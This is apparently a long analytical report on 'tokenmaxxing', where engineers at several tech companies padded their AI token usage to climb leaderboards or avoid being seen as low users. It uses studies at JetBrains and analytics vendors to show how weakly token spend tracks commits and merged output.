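By summer, companies were setting limits. *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (Tan, 2026) reports that Meta announced a limit in June after an "exponential increase" in costs. *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave every division a token budget from July, and that its executive vice-president Jay Parikh wrote to employees that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for". Employees could still follow their own usage on a dashboard.

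In September Meta told its engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact", WIRED reports, quoting The Information. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always judged people by their contributions. But 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, also citing The Information, reports that token use had been among the hundreds of measures in Meta's performance system. Both statements could be true if managers ignored that measure, but engineers had no way to know whether they did. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in an internal memo in April that token use was not a measure of impact, but he had also said publicly of heavy spending, "Keep doing it. No limit."

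Amazon did not go as far as Meta. In October it published a memo to its engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026). Amazon's engineering leaders wrote that token usage and similar metrics were "deeply flawed", and that using them "as a target instead of a measure" could raise costs. But they also found that the metrics correlated well with results, and told engineers that it was appropriate to consider them, "with care and judgement", when thinking about their careers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, quotes their advice that if AI does not help someone's work, "that is a finding, not a failing". Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, points out that the memo leaves open whether the metrics count in formal reviews or promotions.

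### How engineers inflated their figures

The most detailed account comes from a Microsoft engineer who told Gergely, "I'm not ashamed to say I need to do tokenmaxxing". The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times longer than reading the documentation, and had it prototype features that nobody intended to build. The engineer also gave the agent work that would have been faster to do by hand, and the agent failed at it.

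Engineers at the other companies described similar methods.

| Method | Company | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Having an agent build products unrelated to the job | Salesforce | An engineer who spoke to Gergely |
| Looking up colleagues' spending and aiming slightly above the average | Salesforce | The same engineer |
| Leaving agents running for hours | Meta | The Information, on some employees |
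| Telling agents to make meaningless code changes, or running transcription bots | Meta | The Information, on some employees |
| Automating prompts that had nothing to do with the job | Amazon | An employee who did it |
| Running needless tasks through MeshClaw | Amazon | Employees, about their colleagues |

The rows on Meta come via The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* and Shopifreaks' *Meta’s Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026). The Microsoft engineer and the Amazon employee gave the strongest testimony, because they admitted to something that could embarrass them. People who describe colleagues may mistake an unfamiliar way of working for waste. None of these accounts shows how common tokenmaxxing was, or what share of Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens came from it.

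Aiming slightly above the average, which sounds like the mildest of these methods, pushes the average up if enough people do it. If everyone on a team spends 5% more than the previous month's average, the average rises by 5% every month. After a year it is about 80% higher, even though the work is the same and no one's spending has stood out.

An outsider would struggle to tell from the totals who is inflating their token use. In LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026), Manu Narayan, chief information officer at the software company GitLab, asks how anyone could tell whether an engineer sends a model too much context to top the ranking or because the task requires it. Reading the prompts helps, and colleagues at Meta could do that. Engineers there told Gergely that the people at the top of the leaderboard were plainly producing throwaway work.

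### Status and fear

Claudeonomics offered status, but only about one Meta employee in 340 could appear on it at a time, so it mattered most to people who were already heavy users. The Microsoft engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, had no interest in the leaderboard but wanted to avoid being seen as someone who "uses too little AI". The Salesforce engineers who matched their colleagues' averages seem to have had a similar motive, since being slightly above average wins no title but keeps a person from standing out.

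The two motives should affect usage figures differently. Competition for status should raise usage most at the top of the ranking, where one more overnight run can move someone up a place. Fear should raise the lowest figures and cluster people just above whatever minimum or average they believe is safe. A company with everyone's figures could look for both patterns.

Closing a leaderboard removes the status incentive but not the fear of being evaluated on token use, so it matters which motive is driving employees. Amazon had said that token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, but employees did not believe it. "Managers are looking at it," one told the Financial Times, as quoted by NeuronFeed. Amazon then restricted the team-wide statistics so that only the employee and the employee's manager could see an individual's figures. This stopped employees from showing off to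 colleagues, but the managers whom the frightened employees were worried about could still see their figures.

A person can have both motives. The Amazon employee who automated prompts started after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Amazon says it does not track usage as a performance metric, so either a manager departed from the policy or the employee misunderstood the review. The employee came to enjoy climbing the ranking and called it "the most fun I've had at work".

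### A cobra effect

The Microsoft engineer's trick with the documentation shows how a usage metric fails once it becomes a target. The company uses token consumption as a proxy for how well its engineers are adapting to AI. Without a dashboard, an engineer with a question reads the documentation, which uses no tokens. An engineer who believes that low usage carries a penalty asks an agent instead, because that is safer. The agent reads the same pages and returns the same answer, so token consumption rises and the software is no better. The company pays for the tokens and for the time the engineer spends waiting.

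This is a cobra effect, because the engineer had no reason to waste tokens until low usage seemed to carry a penalty. It is the normal kind of cobra effect, since the company overlooked that people can use tokens even when they have no work that needs them.

Employees built the leaderboards at Meta and Amazon, so it is less obvious where the motive to climb them came from. Amazon said that Kirorank was never "a formal or approved tool". But a title like "Token Legend" would have meant little if company leaders had not cared about AI use. A high ranking gave employees status among the colleagues who saw it, and executives had already made AI use look important for careers.

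The harm also went beyond the metric, as Campbell's law would predict. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages, as if the developers who produced it had cared more about the quantity of code than the product. This is their impression, and the outages might have happened without a leaderboard.

If tokenmaxxing was a cobra effect, it should stop when the reward does, so Meta's September announcement provides a natural test. Employees told WIRED that their token consumption was still surging afterwards. But they had begun testing Hatch, a new agent that uses more tokens than their previous tools, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from padding and how much from Hatch.

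### What went wrong without any gaming

Token counts would have misled these companies even if every engineer had been honest.

An engineer at Salesforce might meet the $170 minimum in good faith by giving an agent real tasks that are quicker to do by hand. This is causal Goodhart, because the company has raised the proxy, spending, in a way that does not raise the goal, productivity. Bosworth's argument for unlimited spending invites the same mistake. He said that Meta's best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive as a result. But an exceptional engineer may well find more good uses for agents, in which case skill explains both the spending and the productivity. If so, giving an average engineer the same budget would reproduce the spending but not the productivity.

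The correlation that Amazon's leaders describe has the same weakness. They attribute it partly to greater productivity in the teams that have embraced AI most, but those teams may already have been stronger. The leaders published no figures, unlike Agarwal and colleagues, who compared token spend with commits at JetBrains. A correlation that holds while engineers use AI as they see fit also may not hold once they are advised to consider the same numbers when thinking about their careers. One safeguard in the memo, Tilo reports, is that managers should check that the heaviest users, at the 90th percentile, have increased their delivery in line with their usage.

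The top of Meta's ranking is an example of extremal failure. An engineer who goes from using no tokens to a few million has probably learned to use the tools. At 108,000 tokens a second, most of the consumption must come from agents that nobody is watching closely, so token use may not indicate what it does for engineers who read their agents' work.

Some of the variation in token counts is noise. The invented engineer used 80 million tokens to find one wrong setting, and would have used far fewer with a luckier first guess. Time away from work also lowers a person's total. About two dozen employees whom Meta laid off in May have sued the company, alleging among other things that people on health or family leave could not accumulate usage and were penalised for it. WIRED reports that Meta denies the allegations and says it never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance evaluations.

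When a target is set in dollars, engineers can also raise their spending by choosing a more expensive model. Tan reports that Anthropic's newest model, Fable, cost twice as much as its predecessor, Opus, so an engineer could double the spending on a task by choosing Fable. The engineer might do this to pad the figure or out of habit. Rob May, whose start-up helps companies use AI efficiently, told Tan that many employees now use the most powerful models for everything.

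### The case for leaderboards

Leaderboards were an attempt to get sceptical developers to try AI tools. About 30% of developers trust AI output only "a little" or "not at all", according to a survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), an essay for DORA, accepts that a leaderboard can be a fairly low-stakes way to get such developers to experiment, and points out that a team cannot benefit from tools it never opens. The analyst Gil Luria thought Amazon's reported tokenmaxxing didn't "sound very healthy", but he also says in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) that people are rigid and most will not try something new without an incentive.

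Conaway also argues that a ranking can reveal skilled users. The people who use the most tokens may have worked out methods their colleagues would like to learn, and a company can ask them to teach those methods.

Both benefits are plausible, but a ranking of the heaviest users is a poor way to persuade hesitant developers. They are at the bottom, so a list of 250 people out of 85,000 gives them little to aim for, and its rewards go to people who need no persuading. A minimum like the one at Salesforce reaches hesitant developers directly, but by making them afraid of being flagged. A ranking identifies skilled users well only while nobody is trying to climb it. Once people compete for places, the top includes both inventive engineers and people who left an agent running overnight.

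Conaway concludes that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and reports that some developers withheld their best prompts from colleagues to stay ahead, which would undo much of the benefit of identifying skilled users. Ankit Jain, a company founder quoted by LeadDev, is more sympathetic and says the mistake was "letting an onboarding metric be used for performance-management". This seems right for low token counts, where the difference between no use and some use is informative. It is less convincing as a defence of the leaderboards, which ranked the heaviest users from the start.

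There is little evidence that leaderboards increased useful experimentation. Amazon announced that Kirorank had achieved its aim, but AI tools were improving quickly and adoption would probably have risen anyway.

### Shopify's dashboard

In 2025, the e-commerce company Shopify built the earliest token leaderboard Gergely knows of, and he says it worked well. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, said at the time that the company celebrated the people who used the most tokens, provided they were "doing great work with AI". When someone spent $1,000 a month on Cursor, Thawar wanted to find out why.

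Shopify later renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would not compete to top it. It also added what Thawar calls circuit breakers, which cut off an engineer's access if spending jumps within a day. The engineer can restore access by confirming that the spike was deliberate. These cut-offs caught runaway agents and also exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. This is a good use of a token count because high spending prompts a check without being presumed good or bad.

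The conversations probably had more effect than the new name. Engineers who expect to explain a $1,000 bill have a reason not to run one up for show, and those with a good explanation can teach the head of engineering something. Thawar has also found cost per token more revealing than total spending, because developers with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work. Leaving an agent running longer does not raise the cost per token, but if Shopify rewarded a high figure, developers could raise theirs immediately by choosing a more expensive model.

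These safeguards all address unusually high spending. Someone who padded their usage to just above the team average, as engineers at Salesforce did, would not cause a spike or prompt a visit from Thawar. Employees still have a motive to do this because their token spend appears on their internal profiles, and the chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has called embracing AI "a baseline expectation". Controlling token waste also doesn't protect colleagues' time. Osmonbekov reports that in September Lütke complained about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that create extra work for the people who review them.

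The favourable account of Shopify comes mostly from Thawar, who ran the programme. The programme also started when tools were weaker and bills smaller. Still, the company had a practical way to separate good reasons for heavy use from bad ones, which a ranking alone cannot do.

### Did Meta want the usage itself?

One long-serving engineer at Meta suggested to Gergely that the leaderboard was instead meant to generate training data for Meta's next coding model, "even if no one said it out loud". More AI use produces more traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did, and Meta could train the model on these.

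Meta did want data of this kind. WIRED reports that it ran a project, since paused, that recorded employees' keystrokes and other activity to train AI systems. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, as saying in 2024 that the biggest obstacle for many capabilities was "actually a lack of data". But a company doesn't need a leaderboard to collect data, and Munis reports that an employee built this one independently. No document or named source supports the engineer's guess, so it remains only a possible motive.

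If the guess were correct, token consumption would be a much better proxy for the desired output, records of people working with agents, than it is for useful software. A prototype that the engineer throws away is worthless to the product team, but building it still leaves a record of a person describing a feature and an agent trying to build it. Much of what Gergely calls waste would then have been useful because it produced those records.

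Traces differ in value, so tokenmaxxing would also corrupt the token count as a measure of training data, though less severely. Wang said in the same interview that the data had to be "really high quality". An agent left running overnight without a real task produces many tokens but little that resembles an engineer's work. Questions whose answers are already in the documentation are not much better. If engineers never intend to use the result, their reactions are weak evidence of whether it was good.

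Whether a metric has failed depends on what the company wanted from it, so explanations offered afterwards are hard to assess. Amazon's announcement described Kirorank as a way to create awareness. By that standard, it succeeded even with the employee who automated pointless prompts, since that employee had clearly learned what the tools could do.

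## Token spend and commits at JetBrains

Engineers at Meta and Amazon knew that other people were watching their token totals, so the leaderboards there don't settle whether token spend was ever a good proxy for output. JetBrains, which makes software development tools, set no spending target and let its engineers use coding agents as much as they liked. Agarwal and colleagues used the company's records to measure how closely token spend follows output when nobody has an obvious reason to inflate their spend.

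### How the study worked

Every call that a JetBrains coding agent makes to a model passes through an internal gateway, which logs the time, the model and the number of tokens. The researchers matched these logs to engineers' commits. The two datasets overlapped for five full weeks, from 29 June to 2 August 2026, and covered 404 engineers. "Spend" in the study means tokens, not money, although ranking engineers by the company's internal cost units gave almost the same order.

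The gateway does not log what a call was for, so nobody can trace a token to a commit. The researchers could only check whether more tokens and more commits tend to occur together. They first compared engineers with one another, but a difference in spend may come from the job, since an engineer who maintains a large, old part of the code may need far more context for every change. They therefore also compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes the effect of anything about the person or the job that stays constant.

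In this second comparison, they modelled an engineer's expected tokens in a week as

tokens = exp(c + d × log(commits) + t)

where c is the engineer's own usual level and t is whatever affected everyone that week. The t matters because a new AI model came out during the study and accounted for 45% of all tokens within two weeks. The number of interest is d, the elasticity of tokens with respect to commits. Doubling the commits multiplies the expected tokens by 2 to the power d. If d is 1, twice the commits go with twice the tokens, and if d is 0, tokens don't vary with commits at all.

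Separately, 412 employees, about 16% of the staff, answered an anonymous survey about the AI tools they had used in the past week. Nobody can link the answers to the logs, so the survey suggests what engineers do with agents but not what any particular tokens were used for.

### Twice the commits, 20% more tokens

Agarwal and colleagues estimated d, the elasticity of tokens with respect to commits, at 0.26, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.32. In a week with twice their usual commits, an engineer therefore uses about 20% more tokens (2^0.26 ≈ 1.2). The elasticity of commits with respect to tokens was 0.13, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.32. Engineers therefore made roughly 10% more commits in weeks when they used double their normal number of tokens, and the interval for that increase runs from 2% to 25%.

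Both figures are small because the weeks are scattered widely around any line relating tokens to commits. If every week lay exactly on one line, and twice the commits went with 20% more tokens, then twice the tokens would go with about fourteen times the commits, and the two elasticities would multiply to 1. They actually multiply to 0.03. An unusually high number of tokens in a given week is therefore little help in predicting commits, and vice versa, so the best guess for either stays close to the engineer's usual level.

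Comparing different engineers gave a similar picture. Those who spent twice as many tokens as their colleagues made about 8% more commits.

The researchers tested two reasons the link might look weaker than it is. First, commits are a noisy count, since an engineer can save the same change in one commit or in five. To correct for this, they re-estimated d using only the variation in commits that tracked lines changed, which don't depend on how a change is split. This raised d to 0.48, or about 40% more tokens for twice the commits, which is still well short of proportional. Second, tokens used this week might contribute to next week's commits. But the correlation between tokens and commits was highest on the same day and had disappeared after about four working days, so weekly data capture most of the relationship. Engineers also didn't make bigger commits in the weeks when they used more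 tokens.

The scatter is easiest to see in weeks with similar output. Agarwal and colleagues divided the weeks into fifths by number of commits. Within each fifth, the 90th percentile of spend was 39 to 240 times the 10th, depending on the fifth. If the invented engineer's 120 million tokens were at the 90th percentile for a week with about eight commits, a colleague at the 10th percentile would have made roughly as many commits with 0.5 million to 3 million tokens.

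### Who spends the most

The researchers used facts from the company's records to predict token spend, and measured how much better those predictions were than a plain average. They tested the predictions on engineers or weeks they hadn't used to fit the model. Commits, lines changed, commits linked to bugs and days with a commit together explained 38% of the variation between engineers, but only 13% of the variation between one engineer's weeks. Role, management status and team predicted spend slightly worse than the average did.

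The best predictor of token spend was the engineer's identity, which accounted for 79% of the variation. That figure somewhat overstates how well the model predicts, because the researchers estimated a separate level for each engineer and tested the fit on the same weeks. But there is other evidence that heavy users stay heavy users. When the researchers ranked engineers by spend in odd-numbered weeks and again in even-numbered weeks, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77.

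This is regressional Goodhart, although most of the error isn't luck. Token spend reflects a good deal besides output, much of it lasting differences in how people work. The hypothetical director would therefore not find the problem by counting again next quarter. A manager who saw the same names at the top every month might even take this as proof that the ranking measures ability.

The ranking is slightly informative. Across engineers, spend and commits had a rank correlation of 0.44, not far from the 0.5 in the director's example, so a manager who picked heavy spenders would do somewhat better on commits than one who picked at random. But the size of the gaps between engineers is misleading. Over the five weeks, token use at the 90th percentile of engineers was 71 times that at the 10th. With the estimated elasticity of 0.11 between engineers, a gap that large predicts only about 1.6 times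 as many commits.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why token counts vary so much. It analysed a much larger set of logs, covering a week of GitHub Copilot use by 3.2 million people, and sorted users into five types by how they worked. Average token use per request, counting everything the agent did before it handed control back, ranged from 23,000 in one type to 1.1 million in another. Some of the variation comes from failed tool calls, which occurred in 9% of requests. The agent's repeated attempts could quadruple the computation, because each attempt sent a longer context than the last.

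The programming language also affects token use. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu, Anderson and Guha, who gave five models equally difficult problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Token use varied substantially by language, partly because agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile in the languages they were less proficient in. An engineer who works in OCaml could therefore rank higher on token use because the agent writes OCaml poorly.

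At JetBrains, engineers used the new model more and had longer sessions in weeks when their token spend was higher than their commits would predict. About 31% of their agent calls in those weeks were in sessions of over two hours, compared with 18% in the same engineers' other weeks. Text generated by the model made up less than 1% of the tokens in both kinds of week. The extra tokens were nearly all context, which builds up over a long session.

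### Spending that leaves no commit

Agarwal and colleagues could not determine how many of the tokens without matching commits were wasted, but they estimated lower and upper bounds on how much spend has no connection with the week's commits.

The lower bound includes only tokens from weeks in which an engineer spent more than the median and committed nothing. These came to 3% of all tokens, with an interval of 1.8% to 4.5%. The bound excludes any unconnected spending in weeks with commits. If the invented engineer's 80 million tokens on Monday and Tuesday had not led to any commit, it would still exclude them, because the engineer committed something later in the week.

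For the upper bound, the researchers used the relationship between tokens and commits to estimate how many tokens each engineer would have spent each week if they had made no commits. These estimates added up to 39% of all tokens, with an interval of 31% to 46%. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the relationship. A model in which each extra commit multiplies spend by the same factor put the share at 89%, but it greatly overestimated spending in weeks that actually had no commits. The researchers preferred a curve that rises steeply over the first few commits and then flattens, because its predictions for those weeks were within a few percent of the real total.

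The 39% includes the fixed cost of using an agent, such as loading the project's files. It also includes cases where the agent explained the code and the engineer then wrote the change by hand, so it would be wrong to read the figure as waste. Such cases seem to be common elsewhere. In *SWE-chat*, a dataset of 6,000 agent sessions from open-source developers, people wrote all of the committed code themselves in 23% of sessions. Overall, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in commits.

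Commits are also only a proxy, and they miss work that agents may be good at. In the survey, technical staff who had evaluated one of the two main coding agents reported using it for something other than writing code in 89% of evaluations, while only 63% mentioned coding. The most common other uses were analysing data (52%) and brainstorming (49%), followed by research and planning. One respondent wrote, "I can try things that I was scared to try". If a team builds a prototype and drops a bad idea as a result, the tokens may have been very well spent even if nothing was committed.

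This is a good reason not to treat low commits per token as a sign of waste, but it doesn't show that the tokens were well spent. Respondents ticked the kinds of work they had used the agent for and did not say how much of each they had done. Someone who coded with the agent all week and asked it one research question counts towards the 89%, so the share of tokens that went to research could still be small. The people who answered also had reason to be favourable, since some chose to evaluate a second tool they used. (Among evaluations of tools that the survey assigned, the figure was 83%.)

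The survey also contains evidence of waste. Of 67 written answers about how people had lost time, 49% described output that was wrong, plausible but wrong, or otherwise poor. In 59% of the evaluations, people described at least part of the week's value as experiments and learning with no tangible benefit yet. That answer could describe either useful research or enjoyable but unproductive experimenting.

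Even a strong link between tokens and commits would not have shown whether the tokens were worth buying, because commits are an early step toward released software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that part of the gain never reached software output because code review became a bottleneck.

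### Tokens per commit

An obvious remedy is to divide spend by output, so that engineers who use many tokens must also produce more. Vendors already offer such ratios. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that GitHub's Copilot dashboard now connects AI cost per developer with pull requests per month, and analytics companies report token cost per merged pull request as a return on investment.

The JetBrains elasticities show why this goes wrong. If 120 million tokens and eight commits are a usual week for the invented engineer, we can apply the averages to two other weeks.

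| Week | Tokens | Commits | Tokens per commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 120 million | 8 | 15 million |
| Twice the usual commits | 144 million | 16 | 9 million |
| Twice the usual tokens | 240 million | 8.8 | 27 million |

In the week with twice the commits, tokens rise by a factor of 1.2, so the ratio of tokens to commits falls to 1.2/2 = 0.6 of its usual value. A manager would see a 40% improvement in efficiency, even though the engineer is no better at using agents. In the week with twice the tokens, the same engineer appears about 80% more wasteful. The ratio would be a fair measure of efficiency if tokens rose in proportion to commits, but when d is 0.26 it mostly reflects how many commits the engineer made that week.

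Singling out the worst performers on tokens per commit is risky. Agarwal and colleagues found that the metric ranked engineers fairly consistently overall. But of the 34 engineers in the tenth with the most tokens per commit in odd-numbered weeks, only 17 were also in that group in even-numbered weeks. A manager who questioned all 34 about their token use would have picked half of them because of which weeks the report covered.

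The ratio also includes tokens that led to no commit and commits that used no tokens. Research that ends without a commit therefore makes an engineer look less efficient, and a commit written by hand makes them look more efficient. By this measure, the invented engineer's one-line fix, which took 80 million tokens to find, was the least efficient work of the week, while Thursday's renaming scored very well. An engineer could improve the ratio just by splitting commits.

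A new model can suddenly change the ratio of tokens to commits across a whole company. At the same number of commits, JetBrains engineers used about 45% more tokens in weeks when they worked entirely with the new model than in weeks when they didn't use it. Measuring dollars instead of tokens has the same problem. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the same price per token as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but it divides text into more tokens. In a report on the first half of 2026, the analytics company Jellyfish found that this raised users' effective weekly costs by 15% to 21%.

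Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing engineers' spend on similar tasks instead. To do that, a company would have to record at the gateway which task each agent session was for, and JetBrains did not do this.

### Vendors' data on spend and merged work

Several companies that sell engineering analytics have published figures on their customers' spend and output. These figures cover far more organisations than the JetBrains study, but the vendors only partly disclose their methods and have a commercial interest in persuading companies to track AI spending. Most of the figures also compare different engineers, so they can't separate the effect of spending from differences between the engineers themselves.

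Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) uses data on 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026. Developers in the lowest fifth by spend used about $3 worth of tokens in the quarter and merged 11 pull requests on average. Those in the highest fifth used $1,822 worth and merged 23. Jellyfish puts the token cost of a merged pull request at $0.28 in the lowest fifth and $89.32 in the highest. (Dividing $1,822 by 23 gives only $79, so Jellyfish presumably averaged in a different way.)

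One of the two groups spends about 600 times as much as the other and produces 2.1 times as much output. If each doubling of spend goes with the same percentage increase in output, that increase is about 8%, the same as the difference between engineers at JetBrains. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies cover different companies and measure output differently.

The 300-fold rise in cost per pull request counts only tokens and leaves out developers' pay. Jellyfish puts the pay of a junior developer in the United States at about $12,500 a month, or $37,500 a quarter. If everyone earned that, the total cost of a merged pull request, including pay and tokens, would be about $3,400 in the lowest fifth and about $1,700, or half as much, in the highest.

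The heavy spenders may have merged more pull requests for reasons unrelated to AI. But their tokens add only about 5% to the cost of employing them, so the tokens would pay for themselves if they accounted for even one of the twelve extra pull requests, assuming those are worth as much as the others. The analytics company LinearB also found token costs to be small in *The AI engineering productivity gap* (2026), where developers at the 90th percentile of spend used $481 of tokens a month, under 4% of the full cost of a developer. Output per dollar of tokens is therefore the wrong measure for a company that cares how much useful software it gets for all the time and money it spends.

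Leaving out pay also makes it easy to misread a falling return. Agarwal and colleagues cite another vendor, Weave, which reported that merged output per dollar of tokens fell by about 70% during 2026. At the elasticity of 0.13 that Agarwal and colleagues measured at JetBrains, companies would see the same fall if they bought four times as many tokens at constant prices. Output would rise by about 20%, and output per dollar would fall to about 30% of its earlier level. The ratio does not show whether the extra output is worth more than the extra tokens cost.

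The most favourable figures for heavy spending come from Larridin's *The data behind AI‑powered work* (2026), which covers four weeks of billing up to 2 August. Larridin scores each merged pull request for complexity and quality, and divides engineers into three groups by how much of their shipped output it attributes to AI. The table converts these and the other results to the same terms, assuming a constant percentage increase for each doubling.

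| Source | Weeks or people compared | Extra output that goes with twice the spend |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | The same engineer's weeks | About 10% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Different engineers | About 8% |
| Jellyfish (vendor) | Lowest and highest fifths by spend | About 8% |
| Larridin (vendor) | Engineers with little AI-attributed output | At most 16% |
| Larridin (vendor) | Engineers with some | About 90% |
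| Larridin (vendor) | Engineers with the most | About 130% |

Output rises faster than spend only in the last group. Larridin attributes the difference between its upper two groups to skill, since both work at the same company with the same tools. This is possible, and a complexity score could pick up difficult work that a count of commits misses. But the way engineers were grouped may produce much of the pattern. An engineer who spends heavily on tokens but ships nothing from them has little AI-attributed output, and so cannot be in the top group. Larridin sorted people by whether their AI use led to shipped work, so finding that spending leads to shipped work among those whose use did is close to circular. The groups are also small, at 27 to 46 engineers each. Larridin itself warns that productive engineers may spend more because they ship more, and that its measure makes people who mostly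 review code or run systems look unproductive.

Jellyfish is less careful about cause and effect in its later report. It plots merged pull requests against token use at 324 companies and finds that output rises sharply at the lowest levels of use, then flattens. It concludes that "The first million tokens buys ~11 PRs". But the people who use almost no tokens may be managers who rarely code, or new employees. Giving them a million tokens would not necessarily make them merge as much as colleagues who already use that many. Jellyfish acknowledges that a growing share of agent use goes to prototypes and exploration, which a count of merged pull requests leaves out.

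### Why the 10% is not a forecast

In the JetBrains study, twice the token spend was associated with 10% more commits. The engineers chose their own spending, so this is a correlation. The effect of making engineers spend twice as much could be larger or smaller than 10%.

The estimated effect of token use on commits might be too high, in part because some weeks are busier than others. An engineer who works late before a deadline will probably use more tokens and make more commits, even if the tokens contribute nothing. Comparing engineers with themselves doesn't remove this bias, because the deadline affects only some of their weeks, and the researchers had no record of working hours. The estimate might also be too low, because token counts are so noisy that they could hide a larger benefit from the useful tokens.

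*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves over 43 weeks, allowing for time spent coding and browsing. It measured use by the number of interactions with Copilot instead of tokens. Compared with weeks when they didn't use Copilot, engineers completed 39% more pull requests in weeks of moderate use and 41% more in weeks of heavy use. The small difference between moderate and heavy use fits the JetBrains result quite well, since nearly all the engineers there were already using agents and differed mainly in how much.

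Heilman and colleagues say that only a randomised experiment could directly show what would happen if a company made an engineer use the tool more. A target is one way to do that, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse than the 10%. Engineers who choose freely presumably start with the tasks where an agent helps most. If told to double their spend, they would have to give the agent tasks they had so far thought not worth it, or pad the figure.

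A minimum like Salesforce's would also mainly affect the people who use agents least. At JetBrains, the correlation between an engineer's weekly tokens and weekly commits was 0.37 among those who spent more than three times the median, and 0.01 among those who spent less than a third of it. Some of those light users might benefit from a push to learn the tools, but there is no evidence in their records that their output rises in the weeks when they spend more.

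## Adoption counts and the effect of using AI tools

On 13 April 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge posted that Google's engineers had adopted AI to about the same extent as those at John Deere, the tractor maker. The claim came from a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. According to the friend, Google had the same split as most of the industry: 20% of engineers used agents heavily, 20% refused AI tools, and 60% still used Cursor or a chat tool. Willison (2026) collected the replies. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, wrote, "Over 40K SWEs [software engineers] use agentic coding weekly here". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the post "completely false". A week later Yegge stood by the claim and reported that Google employees from several parts of the company had anonymously supported it.

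Osmani's figure counts anyone who used an agent at least once in a week. Agarwal and colleagues note that some practitioners instead define adoption by a daily token threshold, and Yegge set his at four million tokens a day. The two definitions could give different but accurate adoption figures for the same company, as in this hypothetical example with 100 engineers.

| Engineers | Tokens per day | Weekly agent user? | Over four million a day? |
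|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | No | No |
| 30 | 0.3 million | Yes | No |
| 30 | 3 million | Yes | No |
| 20 | 12 million | Yes | Yes |

Adoption is 80% by Osmani's definition and 20% by Yegge's. If a new model uses 50% more tokens for the same work, the engineers in the third row go from 3 million tokens a day to 4.5 million, and adoption by Yegge's definition rises to 50%, although nobody has changed how they work. Osmani's weekly count stays at 80%.

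The weekly count is steadier, but it includes anyone who asks an agent a single question. One long session in a large code base might be enough to reach four million tokens a day, since at the JetBrains ratio of 400 tokens sent for each one received, the model would write only about 10,000 of them. Osmani's figure also can't be compared with Yegge's percentages without the total number of engineers, because 40,000 users would be 80% of 50,000 engineers but 40% of 100,000.

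### Why heavy users might produce more anyway

Neither definition covers whether the engineers produce more. Comparing users with non-users seems like the obvious way to find out. *How to Be Wrong*, a lesson on measuring AI tools, gives the example of fifty developers who volunteer to use an AI assistant and close 25% more tickets a week than fifty who don't.

The assistant may have caused the difference, but there are other explanations. Skilled developers may find more uses for the assistant, and would have closed more tickets than their colleagues even without it. People who volunteer to try new tools may also be more enthusiastic about their work. A deadline can make someone both use the assistant more and close more tickets in the same week. The kind of task matters too, since a routine form is easy to hand to an assistant and quick to finish, while a fault that makes payments fail at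 random may be hard to hand over and slow to fix.

Comparing people with themselves over time, as in the JetBrains study, controls for skill and lasting enthusiasm but not for deadlines or tasks, which change from week to week. Comparing a whole company before and after it buys the tools doesn't help much either. In another example from the lesson, a company that introduced AI tools in January was shipping faster by June, but it had also hired three developers and changed its cloud provider.

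### The same engineer in different weeks

In the Microsoft study, which ran from February to December 2025, Heilman and colleagues sorted each engineer's weeks into four levels by the number of interactions with GitHub Copilot (suggestions, prompts and accepted suggestions).

| Copilot use | Interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Extra pull requests compared with no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.5% | |
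| Low | 1–41 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| Moderate | 42–164 | 22.5% | 39.4% |
| High | 165 or more | 22.4% | 40.5% |

The percentages come from a model of the pull requests an engineer completes:

expected pull requests = exp(a + w + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours + u)

Here a and w stand for the engineer and the week, as c and t did in the JetBrains model, and u is the effect of Copilot use. For high use, u is 0.340, and exp(0.340) is about 1.405, which gives the 40.5%. Controlling for coding hours accounts for busy weeks, at least if the extra work happens in a code editor or a browser. The researchers found that pull requests rise less than proportionally with hours, and engineers also use Copilot more in long weeks, so the simpler approach of dividing pull requests by coding hours would have distorted the result.

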